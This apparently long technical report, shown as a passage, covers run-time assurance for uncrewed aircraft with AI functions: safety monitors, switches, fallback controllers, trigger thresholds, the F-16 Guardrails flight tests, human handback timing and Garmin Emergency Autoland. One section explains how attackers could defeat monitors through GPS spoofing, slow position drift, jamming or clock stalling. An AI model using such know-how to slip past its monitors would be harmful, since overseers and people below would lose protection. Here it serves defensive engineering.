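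That argument fails if the monitor itself is faulty. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes how engineers justified flying monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a change to autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers wrote the properties to be monitored in Copilot, a specification language that generates the flight code, and proved that the code matched the specification. They used randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash and that there was a limit to the time and memory they used. Such a proof cannot show that the engineers specified the right properties.

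### What the ASTM practice requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), or F3269-21, applies the pattern to uncrewed aircraft. ASTM calls the AI function the "complex function" and surrounds it with four components:

- **Input manager:** collects data from sensors and other sources, checks them for consistency and passes on only data that the other components can trust.
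- **Safety monitor:** continuously evaluates the aircraft, the complex function or both, and decides which source should have control.
- **Switch:** passes exactly one source's commands to the aircraft.
- **Recovery function:** generates the commands that keep the aircraft in a safe state. There may be several, and each corresponds to a fallback controller.

All four must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on a safety assessment of the particular aircraft. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), for example, puts the monitor, which can overrule the other components, at development assurance level B. The flight software is at level C and the swarm software at level D, which are less strict.

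ASTM also distinguishes between a predefined bound and a trigger threshold. The aircraft must not cross the bound, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. The threshold lies inside the bound, where there is still time to respond. The system protects only against conditions that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. On the cargo aircraft, the autopilot could easily steer round a new crane, but only if a sensor detects it.

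F3269-21 allows a human to act as the complex function or as a recovery function. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter jets fits the first case fairly well, because the pilot is the part that nobody can verify. Auto GCAS compares the flight path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

A human recovery function is harder to arrange than an automatic one, because the person needs a working link and time to take over. In the radio gap, the cargo aircraft has to rely on the automatic one.

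ASTM describes the practice as guidance for the evidence an applicant gives to a regulator. The practice does not cover the integration of hardware and software, and ASTM warns that its architecture may not suit every use. NASA has also published guidelines on run-time assurance (Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo, 2024).

### Setting the threshold

In the 2017 edition of the practice, ASTM broke down the time a recovery takes. The sensors need time to deliver data, the monitor to reach a decision, the recovery function to start and the aircraft to complete the manoeuvre. For a limit on position, those times become distances:

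trigger distance = ground speed × (sensing delay + decision delay + starting delay) + position error + distance the response needs + margin

Suppose the cargo aircraft is flying straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace, near the town, with the maximum tailwind of 10 m/s and a ground speed of 60 m/s. If the delays add up to four seconds, it covers 240 metres before it begins to turn. A turn at 20 degrees of bank then carries it another 930 metres towards the edge, including about 250 metres of wind drift. To allow for a possible 30-metre error in the position estimate and a 100-metre margin as well, the monitor has to trigger the turn 1.3 km before the edge.

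A tighter turn allows the fallback to start later. At 30 degrees of bank, the turn needs only 590 metres, and the threshold falls to 960 metres. If the response depends on a human who needs 15 seconds to take over, the aircraft flies another 900 metres in that time, and the threshold for the 20-degree turn rises to 2.2 km.

Fuel limits need the same allowance for error. The aircraft needs 21.7 kg of fuel when it leaves its hold. If the fuel gauge can read half a kilogram too high, the limit should be 22.2 kg, slightly above the 22 kg in the table.

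F3269-21 allows thresholds to be fixed or to vary during the flight. A fixed threshold has to be set for the worst wind. In a 10 m/s headwind, the turn towards the town needs only 780 metres in all, so a threshold of 1.3 km triggers it more than 500 metres too early. A threshold that varies with the wind avoids this but depends on a good wind estimate and enough computing power.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method in which engineers do most of the analysis at the design stage and the vehicle adapts the result to its situation as it moves. In one set of three runs, the vehicle stayed within a metre of its intended path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The method had worked in simulation, but in physical tests the vehicle behaved in ways the model left out,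 so the researchers had to add safety margins. A threshold calculated from a simulated aircraft will probably need a safety margin too.

### Late switches and false alarms

Moving the threshold outwards reduces the risk of switching too late but causes more false alarms, and small error rates add up. The cargo flight takes 30 minutes, so a monitor that checks the aircraft five times a second makes 9,000 checks. If each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on the flight is 59 per cent:

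1 − (1 − 0.0001)^9000 ≈ 0.59

If sensor errors are independent, requiring three alarms in a row makes a false response extremely unlikely. It delays a genuine response by only 0.4 seconds, in which the aircraft covers 24 metres. However, sensor errors are rarely independent. A GPS signal that reflects off a hillside can be wrong for many checks in a row, and requiring repeated alarms then does very little to prevent a false response.

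Even a monitor that catches most failures can waste more time than it saves if it raises too many false alarms. *RESCUE* (2026) studies monitors for robots whose learned models turn images and instructions into movements. One monitor caught 88 per cent of failures, and each alarm stopped and reset the robot. The resets saved time overall only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.01 per cent. The monitor's nominal rate was 5 per cent and its actual rate was 7.25 per cent, so the resets lost time overall.

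A missed failure is worse for an aircraft operator than for the robot's, so the break-even rate will differ, and it will also differ between responses. If a missed failure is a thousand times as bad as a needless diversion, an operator could accept hundreds of needless diversions for each failure caught, but not hundreds of needless flight terminations. A mild response such as disconnecting the AI function can start early, while termination must start later and needs stronger evidence than the lost GPS signal that triggered the Matternet drone's parachute.

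ASTM also warned in 2017 that nuisance triggers undermine users' confidence in the system. A remote pilot who has seen many needless diversions may be tempted to cancel the next one, even if it is needed.

### When the AI function may come back

The definition must also specify what happens once the trigger condition clears. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two designs. An unlatched switch returns control to the AI function as soon as the condition clears. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met.

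Without a latch, control can pass back and forth repeatedly. If a faulty AI function steers an aircraft towards a boundary, the fallback turns it away, the condition clears, and the AI function regains control and steers towards the boundary again. Something could go wrong at each changeover.

A latch can stay in force until someone has found the cause. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a walking factory robot that stops if someone crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop. Under a machine safety principle called "no automatic restart", it may not move again until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop.

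A permanent latch keeps the AI function off for the rest of the flight after a fault. This helps because a fault that disappears by itself may well return, and it leaves testers with fewer sequences to cover. But a robot can stand still while someone investigates, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying without the function. If the function detects traffic, a brief sensor fault could leave the aircraft without traffic detection for hours. An attacker would need to cause only one bad reading to disable the function for the whole flight.

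Another option is to set a minimum time in fallback. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) proposes this for drones that use language models. A switch tracks the share of recent data and decisions that the safety checks reject. If the share exceeds a limit, a simple fixed scheduler takes over for at least a set time, and the language model returns only after an equally long run without a rejection. This limits the damage from a brief fault and prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth. But a period without rejections does not prove that the cause has gone, particularly if an attacker knows how long to wait.

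The release condition should also be stricter than the trigger. The 2023 report *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* defines a "safe" and a "safer" condition, and requires the system to reach the safer one within a set time. A wide gap between the two prevents control from switching back and forth. If the cargo aircraft turned away from the town at 1.3 km, for example, the fallback might keep control until the aircraft was 2.5 km away and flying parallel to the boundary.

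For the cargo mission, a permanent latch is better when the AI function itself fails, because the autopilot can fly the accepted route without it. The table in the definition already keeps the function off until landing. A traffic manoeuvre can end automatically, as an Auto GCAS recovery does when the aircraft is clear of the ground. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was malfunctioning. A limit of, say, two temporary recoveries before the latch becomes permanent would address this.

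### Correcting commands instead of switching

A safety filter changes an unsafe command just enough to respect the limit, whereas a switch removes all of the AI function's control, even if only one command was slightly unsafe. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) compares several designs for spacecraft. Filters that act on the autonomous controller's inputs tend to intervene unnecessarily and cannot directly enforce some low-level limits. Filters with access to low-level controls can enforce several limits at once with smaller interventions.

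Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures how much margin remains before a limit. The usual condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here h is the margin, for example the aircraft's height above an altitude floor. It is positive on the safe side and zero at the floor. The rate at which the margin changes, dh/dt, depends on the command the aircraft receives. The positive constant α sets how quickly the aircraft may use up its margin, and the minus sign allows the margin to shrink.

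With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 200 metres above the floor may descend at up to 20 m/s. The limit falls to 5 m/s at 50 metres and to zero at the floor. If the aircraft drops below the floor, h is negative, so the condition requires it to climb. At each moment the filter outputs the permitted command closest to the AI function's command.

An aircraft cannot change its motion instantly. If it is diving at 20 m/s, it may have no available command that satisfies the condition in time. The margin therefore has to account for how the aircraft can still change its motion, as well as its current position.

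### The F-16 tests

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, handle this by continually simulating an escape. Their filter, Guardrails, predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now and flew it for the next T seconds. The margin is then the smaller of two numbers:

margin = min(smallest h during the manoeuvre, h_b at its end)

The first term is positive only if the aircraft stays within all its limits on the way. The second, h_b, is positive only if the aircraft ends in a condition that the backup controller can maintain. A positive margin therefore means that the aircraft can still escape, at least in the simulation.

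Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × margin), or 1 if the margin is zero or less

The constant β sets how close to the limit the filter starts to take over. Suppose the margin is a time to collision and β is 0.2 per second. The backup has about 2 per cent of the control with 20 seconds left, 14 per cent with 10 seconds, 37 per cent with 5 seconds, and full control at the limit. This method avoids some laborious calculations that ordinary barrier-function filters need, which matters for a model as complex as an aircraft's.

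Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and be flown by an AI. In these tests, however, Guardrails supervised a human pilot. The US Air Force Test Pilot School carried out 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The tests covered limits on g-force (0.2 to 4 g), altitude (18,700 to 22,700 feet) and position (a boundary on the map called a geofence), separately and in combination. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The pilot tried to break the limits, and in one test kept trying during a ten-minute run.

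Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and never crossed the geofence. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft flew parallel to the fence. When the pilot turned away from a limit, they regained control almost immediately. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot never lost control completely.

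The g limit held less well, and the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g. Guardrails limited the command, but the real aircraft overshot the command. The simplified model predicted no overshoot. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, λ rose and fell, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down. A stronger blend would have reduced the bouncing, but the team did not want to leave the pilot with less control. Guardrails also intervened rather far from the altitude floor.

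A more worrying side effect was that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model left out changes in airspeed, because Guardrails did not control it, and there was no limit on pitch or angle of attack. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding both. Without them, a filter can bring an aircraft closer to a stall even while enforcing every limit it has been given.

The tests are strong evidence that the method can work on a real, fast aircraft. Earlier work on barrier functions for fixed-wing aircraft, such as *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), was limited to theory and simulation. But 14 successes in 14 trials rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Singletary also runs a company that develops such filters commercially. It is also uncertain how well Guardrails would supervise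 an AI. The pilot tried hard to break the limits, but a human hand moves a stick fairly smoothly, while a faulty neural network could change its command at every computing step.

Unlike switching, blending can also steer the aircraft toward a hazard that both functions would avoid. If the AI function steers left of the town and the backup steers right, the average of the two points at the town. With Guardrails, the backup eventually takes full control because λ reaches 1 at the limit, but the aircraft has wasted some of its margin by then. Correction therefore suits a working function that occasionally issues excessive commands. When the function has crashed or its data are wrong, there is nothing useful to blend, and the aircraft should switch. The cargo aircraft needs only the switch, because its AI function proposes routes and little is lost when a proposal is rejected.

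### NASA's risk monitor for small drones

A small drone may have several problems at once, each with its own response. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA system that tracks the hazards together and selects one response. The system ran separately from the autopilot of an eight-rotor research drone because the autopilot was an off-the-shelf product not certified to a high standard.

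| Hazard | What the system measures | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of navigation | Number of GPS satellites and their geometry | Land immediately |
| Lost command link | Radio control signal | Land at a vertiport or return |
| Lost link to the planning software | Signal strength at both ends | Hold position |
| Power failure in the research equipment | Battery voltage, current and temperature | Land at a vertiport or return |
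| Loss of control | Wind, autopilot health, motor battery, motors, vibration | Depends on the likelihood and on the people below |
| Obstacle or restricted area nearby | Distance compared with a threshold | Hold position |
| Leaving the permitted area | Where the drone would fall if all power failed | Hold position, then land if the warning becomes critical |

About once a second, a Bayesian network combines separate pieces of evidence to estimate how likely each of the first five hazards is. Some of the probabilities built into the network come from experts' judgement. For loss of control, the system also estimates the chance of seriously injuring or killing someone on the ground, using the predicted impact point, population data and the shelter that roofs provide.

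If several hazards call for different responses, the system chooses the one the operator ranked highest. In the tests, landing immediately ranked first, then landing at a vertiport or returning, then holding position, then continuing. Before sending a command, the system checks that the autopilot can change to the chosen mode. If data stop arriving, it reports them missing and does not rely on old values.

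Ancel and colleagues first ran 92 cases on the bench by replaying altered flight records. The initial run exposed a design error, and all 92 cases passed after they fixed it. They chose the cases to cover every entry in the network's tables but not every combination of failures, which would have been impractical to test.

On 16 March 2022, the drone flew a triangle of about 1.6 km through a simulated city, at up to 104 metres. The team had adjusted the thresholds so that alarms would occur at set points. At one point, the likelihood of losing control was 10 per cent and the chance of a casualty was 31 per cent, so the system recommended returning. Further on, the likelihood of losing control was the same, but the system recommended continuing because a building would have sheltered the people below. Later, the drone came too close to a building, which required a hold, while its estimated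 battery life fell below two minutes, which required a landing. The system selected the landing because it ranked higher.

The system did not send any of these choices to the autopilot, so the flight tested how the system chose responses but not how it controlled the aircraft. The last landing recommendation relied on a battery estimate that still needed calibration. Ancel (2024) describes later tests of a design that can carry out the responses automatically or through the pilot.

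The fixed ranking is easy to check, but it can lead to a bad choice. When the system recommended landing immediately, it estimated a 71 per cent chance of a casualty if the drone lost control. Landing may still have been right if the drone had only two minutes of battery left, because it would have had few alternatives. With ten minutes left, a hold followed by a short flight to an empty roof might have been safer. The cargo aircraft's definition partly avoids this problem by specifying the landing sites, so "land" never means landing on whatever is below.

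Another weakness is that the system's parts had different levels of assurance. The part that warned of leaving the permitted area met NASA's standard for safety-critical software. The parts that assessed the other risks and selected the response were being developed to a lower, non-safety-critical standard. That was reasonable for a research flight, but in an operational system, an error in selecting the response could lead to the wrong manoeuvre even when the warning was correct.

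### False and hostile triggers

Interference can trigger an unnecessary response or cause a necessary one to fail. A jammer can drown out satellite signals or the radio link. A more capable attacker can send false satellite signals, so that the aircraft calculates a wrong position that appears reliable. Such attacks undermine the usual estimates of a monitor's reliability. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns radio networks, notes that existing guarantees assume the monitor's errors are zero or random. An attacker who deliberately hides failures may cause a monitor to miss all of them, even if it misses only one in a thousand by chance.

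The cargo aircraft treats satellite navigation as lost after ten seconds without a position. False signals would not set off this trigger, because the aircraft would still have a position. The definition therefore needs another trigger for when the satellite position and the motion sensors disagree by more than their combined error. This could still miss an attacker who shifts the position slowly. A false signal that moves the calculated position sideways by 1 m/s creates a difference of only 10 metres in ten seconds, well within the normal 30-metre error, but puts the aircraft 600 metres off course after ten minutes. The motion sensors may not reveal the shift, because their own error also grows with time. The monitor therefore also needs a source whose error does not grow, such as ground beacons or a camera that matches the terrain to a map.

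If two sources disagree, the monitor can detect that something is wrong but not which source is at fault. A third source can settle the disagreement if it does not share the same weakness. Receivers for two satellite systems may not be independent enough, since one jammer can often block both. If sources must agree before a drastic response, an attacker could prevent that response by silencing one of them. The definition should state what evidence is enough when a source is missing.

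An attacker could also target the clock. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulated swarm whose safety software rejected any data that seemed too old. When the researchers stalled its clock, all the data failed this check and the whole swarm stopped. On flying aircraft, that could trigger every fallback at once. The paper recommends a separate timer on the safety hardware. It also recommends that this hardware block commands at the motors and control surfaces, so that no later software can undo its decision.

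The same simulation produced a collision without any attack on the drones' sensors. Each repeated confirmation of an intruder created a new mission for the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, a different drone became the nearest, so two drones flew to the same target and collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning each target only once. Triggers and contingency commands must both be safe to repeat.

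The fallback must not depend on the signal that has just failed. If the cargo aircraft can't trust its satellite positions, it needs another landing aid at the destination or must land on the listed empty ground. A fallback controller that shares code or training data with the AI function could also fail when that function does. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is a fault that affects every identical copy of a program, and the established defence is to use different designs.

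Planners can also reduce what an attacker gains by choosing responses that do little harm when triggered needlessly. If somebody jams the cargo aircraft's radio link after the gap, the aircraft continues to its destination and lands as planned. A rule to divert or end the flight whenever the link is lost would let anyone with a jammer choose where aircraft came down. For each trigger, planners should therefore ask what would happen if somebody set it off deliberately at the worst point on the route.

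## Handing control back to a human

ASTM's practice allows a human to act as a recovery function, so a person can take over when a monitor detects a fault. But the aircraft keeps moving while that person works out what has happened. Like any other response, handback (the transfer of control from automation to a human who has accepted it) therefore needs a time limit and a backup.

### The steps of a handback

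Two pilots who share a cockpit have a routine for swapping control. One says "you have control", the other replies "I have control", and the first confirms it. At every moment exactly one of them is flying, and both know which. A handback from automation needs the same certainty, but it also needs an explanation, because the person taking over may have been looking at something else. On the cargo aircraft in the invented mission, it could go like this:

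1. The ground station sounds an alarm that the remote pilot cannot mistake for a routine message, and shows which aircraft is in trouble.
2. The screen explains what has failed, what the aircraft is doing now, which responses are still possible and how many seconds remain to choose one.
3. The remote pilot in command, or the named deputy, accepts control by pressing a button. Silencing the alarm does not count as acceptance.
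4. The aircraft starts to obey that person's commands and ignores proposals from the AI function.
5. The aircraft reports who has control. The pilot makes a small change of heading and checks that the aircraft follows it.
6. If nobody accepts in time, the aircraft flies the default response in the safe-state definition.

Switching off the AI function completes none of these steps. The cargo aircraft's autopilot keeps flying, but the remote pilot may not know that anything has changed. If a designer treats the switch-off as a handback and lets the autopilot disengage too, nobody is flying the aircraft.

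*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) method for searching a design for gaps in authority, where nobody has control, and overlaps, where two parties do. The MIT team also examined 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems and recorded nine patterns, one of which is the transfer of authority. Systems not yet in service tended to show more of these patterns than systems already flying, which suggests that handbacks will become more complicated. However, the team took most of its examples from research papers on teaming, so the sample may not be typical.

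The planners must also decide whether the monitor stays on after the transfer. In the F-16 tests, the Guardrails filter supervised a human pilot. Keeping the monitor on in the same way would stop a confused remote pilot from flying the cargo aircraft over the town. But a pilot may need to cross the boundary to avoid a collision. A sensible compromise is to keep the monitor on and give the pilot a separate override.

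### Whether there is time

Handback may be the first response only if the pilot can finish it before any harm occurs:

time to harm > alerting + understanding + link delay + manoeuvre

The time to harm ends at a collision, a loss of control or a boundary violation, whichever would come first. Understanding includes deciding what to do.

Suppose the cargo aircraft has turned towards the town to avoid traffic, and its traffic detection then fails 3 km from the edge of its permitted airspace. At 50 m/s it will reach the edge in 60 seconds, or in 50 seconds with the strongest permitted tailwind, and all the steps together must fit within that time. The next table subtracts from it everything except the pilot's thinking time, using the turn at 20 degrees of bank and the position error from the earlier threshold calculation.

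| | Still air (50 m/s) | 10 m/s tailwind (60 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the edge in a straight line | 60 s | 50 s |
| Distance the turn uses, as flying time | 14 s | 15.5 s |
| Position error and margin, as flying time | 2.6 s | 2.2 s |
| Four radio messages at one second each | 4 s | 4 s |
| Left for noticing, understanding and accepting | 39 s | 28 s |

The four messages are the alert, the acceptance, the confirmation and the pilot's first command. One second for each is more than enough over a direct radio link. With the fixed threshold of 1.3 km, the monitor starts an automatic turn after 34 seconds in still air and 28 seconds in the tailwind, so the offer to the pilot has to expire by then. The simplest rule is to let it expire after 28 seconds in any wind.

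Whether a remote pilot can take over in 28 seconds has to be measured. Neogi and colleagues want safety analysts to include the pilot's response time whenever they rely on the pilot to deal with a failure, but they give no measured times. The pilot at Docklands took five seconds to resend the failed loiter command, but was already watching the swarm. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands an aircraft if its pilot is incapacitated, waits about two minutes after an automatic activation before it begins autonomous flight, so that a pilot can cancel it. In two minutes the cargo aircraft flies 6 km, twice the distance to the edge. But that delay is designed to allow for false alarms, and a pilot may need far less time to take over.

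An operator would do better to time its own pilots. During ordinary shifts, a simulator at the real ground station could produce a failure without warning and record how long the pilot takes to give the first correct command. The slow results matter more than the average. If the average is 15 seconds but one pilot in ten needs 40, one handback in ten will fail. As with the parachute tests, it takes many trials to show that failures are rare. If pilots succeed within 28 seconds in all of 59 trials, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 20 handbacks will be late. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a thousand will be late takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Few operators will run that many, so a handback needs a default response even after careful testing.

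In this example the automatic turn is the better first response, because the pilot gains nothing by making the same turn by hand and might make it late. Once the aircraft is flying parallel to the edge, only fuel limits how long it can continue, and the pilot has minutes to decide what to do next. Offering control first makes more sense when the pilot has a real choice and plenty of time, such as when the AI function fails in cruise and the pilot can either return or divert.

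### Staying aware through a long watch

The remote pilot of the cargo aircraft may watch for half an hour without having to do anything, and then repeat this all day. A frequently cited 1951 report on air navigation, by Fitts and others, calls people poor *passive* monitors, which Neogi and colleagues point out is a narrower claim than the common one that people are bad at monitoring. Some lapses come from the limits of human attention, but others come from displays and tasks that fit people badly, which designers can fix. A common mistake is to give the machine everything it does well, which leaves the human with too little to do to stay aware of the situation. Pilots in this position respond slowly, and over the years they may also lose the skill they need to take over.

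Neogi and colleagues describe a monitoring experiment in which researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of cookie deliveries, with five electric vehicles making 60 flights. One vehicle had a degraded battery and would eventually set off without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied what each team member knew and when the checks took place. No form of monitoring achieved perfect detection, and accuracy depended heavily on who had the information and when they checked. When the workload rose, checks came too late to help.

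The team members were computer models, so the experiment could not show how boredom or fatigue affects monitoring. It is still useful because it found that monitors can miss faults even when they never get bored. The researchers also note that a skipped check usually has no visible consequence, so nobody learns from it. Airlines counter this with crew procedures that require monitoring.

The cargo mission already includes one such check, when the remote pilot confirms before the radio gap that the alternate is open. If the ground station also prompts the pilot for the fuel state at that point, the pilot has an up-to-date understanding of the flight just before the period when nobody can intervene. Another check at 48 km, when the link returns, would help with the approach. If there were too many checks, the pilot would probably start clicking through them without thinking.

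Frequent false alarms also weaken a pilot's response. A team led by Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, built a software co-pilot that learned when the pilot wanted to hear about disagreements between position sensors during landing. False alarms fell when the software learned separate preferences for each type of error and each phase of flight. Neogi and colleagues describe training in which a script stood in for the pilot. The learned preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials, but real pilots may be less consistent. Adapting alarms to a pilot's preferences is also risky, because a pilot who dislikes warnings will get fewer of them and may not get the one that starts a handback.

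### One person and several aircraft

One remote pilot may supervise several cargo aircraft. Suppose each needs the pilot's attention for 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If a fault occurs on one of ten aircraft, the chance that at least one of the other nine already needs the pilot is:

1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 0.37

With five aircraft, it is about 19 per cent. If the other problem takes three minutes to resolve, the 28 seconds will run out first. The calculation is also optimistic, because problems often occur together. A line of storms or a failed ground antenna can affect the whole fleet within a minute, leaving the pilot with ten alarms to prioritise.

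A second supervisor helps only if the ground station makes clear which of the two should answer. If the alarm goes to both, each may assume the other will respond. If it goes to the pilot first and then to the deputy, the waiting times add up. Two 20-second offers would take 40 seconds, which is longer than the 28 seconds available. Operators of large fleets can use handback mainly for slow problems, such as an airfield closing, and should leave fast ones to the aircraft.

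Neogi and colleagues expect displays for such work to be hard to design, since the displays have to keep pilots busy enough to respond quickly without overloading them. At the time of their paper, the FAA was already approving some operations in which a small team supervises a larger number of small drones, by granting waivers from its normal rules case by case. Neogi and colleagues expect approvals for riskier operations to follow in stages.

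### When the pilot cannot respond

In a two-pilot crew, a second qualified human can take over if one pilot is incapacitated. *A pilot incapacitated, a crash landing and a close call* (Skores, 2026) reports that the captain of an Air Canada flight from Newark to Halifax had a medical emergency in June 2026. The first officer took over and landed in Boston with 61 passengers. According to a passenger, a flight attendant had to pull the captain from the cockpit, and passengers then restrained him for about 40 minutes. A person who is no longer fit to fly may therefore still be at the controls, and a system that tests only for activity could miss this.

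An aircraft with one pilot has no such reserve, although passengers have occasionally taken over. AIN's *NTSB* (2026), an article in the trade publication Aviation International News, covers a flight to Bakersfield, California, on 4 October 2024. The 78-year-old pilot of a King Air C90A, a twin-engine turboprop, had a fatal cardiac arrest in the air. A passenger without a pilot's certificate landed the aircraft with radio instructions from air traffic controllers.

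Sometimes nobody on board can take control. On 25 October 1999, a Learjet 35 lost cabin pressure. Controllers got no answer from its pilots for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. According to the trade publication The Air Current, this crash directly inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland.

A remote pilot can collapse too, or leave the desk. The radio link still works, so the aircraft has no reason to declare lost link. The only sign may be that nobody accepts a handback or answers a routine check, so the cargo aircraft's safe-state definition should treat an unanswered handback offer as a trigger, even when the signal is perfect.

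### How Emergency Autoland works

Garmin is a US avionics maker, and Autoland is conventional software with no learned model in control. It is in effect a stored response for a flight whose pilot has stopped responding. Anybody on board can start it by pressing a guarded red button, and it can also start in three other ways:

- If a pilot flies outside the normal limits, the autopilot first nudges the controls. If the pilot fights this for a while, it levels the wings, and if nobody then intervenes, Autoland starts. AOPA, the US pilots' association, describes this sequence.
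- If the cabin loses pressure, a function called Emergency Descent Mode takes the aircraft down to air that people can breathe more easily. Its default is to turn left by 90 degrees and descend to 15,000 feet (4,600 metres). If nobody has cancelled it by then, Autoland follows.
- If the pilot does nothing at all for long enough, Autoland starts too.

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that after erratic flying or an emergency descent, the system checks whether the pilot responds before it activates. Most of the other details come from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for British pilots and controllers.

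Once active, Autoland sets the emergency transponder code 7700 and broadcasts a mayday. Unless terrain is close, it then flies straight and level for 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other traffic. It looks for airports within 200 nautical miles (370 km) or the remaining fuel range, whichever is less, and ranks them by factors such as weather, wind and runway length. It then flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes to a stop and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

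A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing either the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the "AP" key on the autopilot panel. The display then confirms the cancellation and shows how to restart Autoland, according to a copy of Garmin's press release on 50SKYSHADES. With one press, the pilot therefore accepts control, receives it and gets confirmation. The explanation the pilot gets is weaker. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* describes how the screens change from a pilot's display to a simplified one for passengers, with instructions such as to keep hands and feet away from the controls. This suits a frightened passenger, but a pilot deciding whether to take over needs more information.

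Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, does not follow controllers' instructions and does not respond to the collision-avoidance system's commands. It will not abandon the landing if something is on the runway. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns. According to an FAA overview from the system's early days, it does not check notices of closed runways. By 2024, newer software could read digital notices, but not every aircraft had that software.

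### The King Air over Colorado

On 20 December 2025, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, in a King Air B200 to reposition it without passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* gives the fullest account of the flight. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the cabin suddenly lost pressure during the climb through 23,000 feet (7,000 metres). At that height, people without extra oxygen can typically think clearly for only a few minutes. Both pilots put on their masks at once. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

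The pilots were conscious and could have cancelled it with one press, but they let it continue. Their employer said they did so because of cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. The company said the pilots monitored the flight and were ready to take over if anything malfunctioned.

Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just left the same airport, heard the automated calls on the emergency frequency, and then someone who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask. That person reported a loss of pressure, made a few more calls and went silent. Another pilot in the area recorded one of the King Air's crew explaining that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio added that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency.

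A synthetic voice on the tower frequency announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing on runway 30R in 19 minutes. The King Air was two miles from the airport but had to fly a wide circle before it could line up with the runway. The controller told other traffic that the King Air had no radio and cleared the plane to land on any runway. As the plane approached, the controller closed the airport and could not tell another pilot when it would reopen.

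The King Air landed safely at about 2:20 p.m. and stopped on the runway. Niles's *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over* reports that the pilots needed no medical treatment. The next day, the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin called the event the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency.

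The word "incapacitation" came from a fixed message. Autoland cannot measure whether a pilot is conscious. It detects only that nobody has cancelled, so it cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided not to cancel from one who has passed out. The pilots had not spoken publicly by mid-January, so it is unclear whether they saw the two-minute warning and let it run out, or were too busy with the masks and the descent to deal with it.

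The FAA opened an investigation, and the headline of AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* also names the NTSB. Neither agency appears to have published findings, so the cause of the pressure loss is still unknown. The account of what happened in the cockpit comes from the operator, which has an interest in defending its crew. Garmin maintained that the system had performed as expected, according to AIN (2026).

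### Should the crew have cancelled?

The Air Current reports that the flight manual supplement for this type of King Air restricts Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told the publication that partially incapacitated pilots may also use it. King Air Magazine describes it as a tool for other emergencies too. The operator relied on the pilot in command's emergency authority under US rules.

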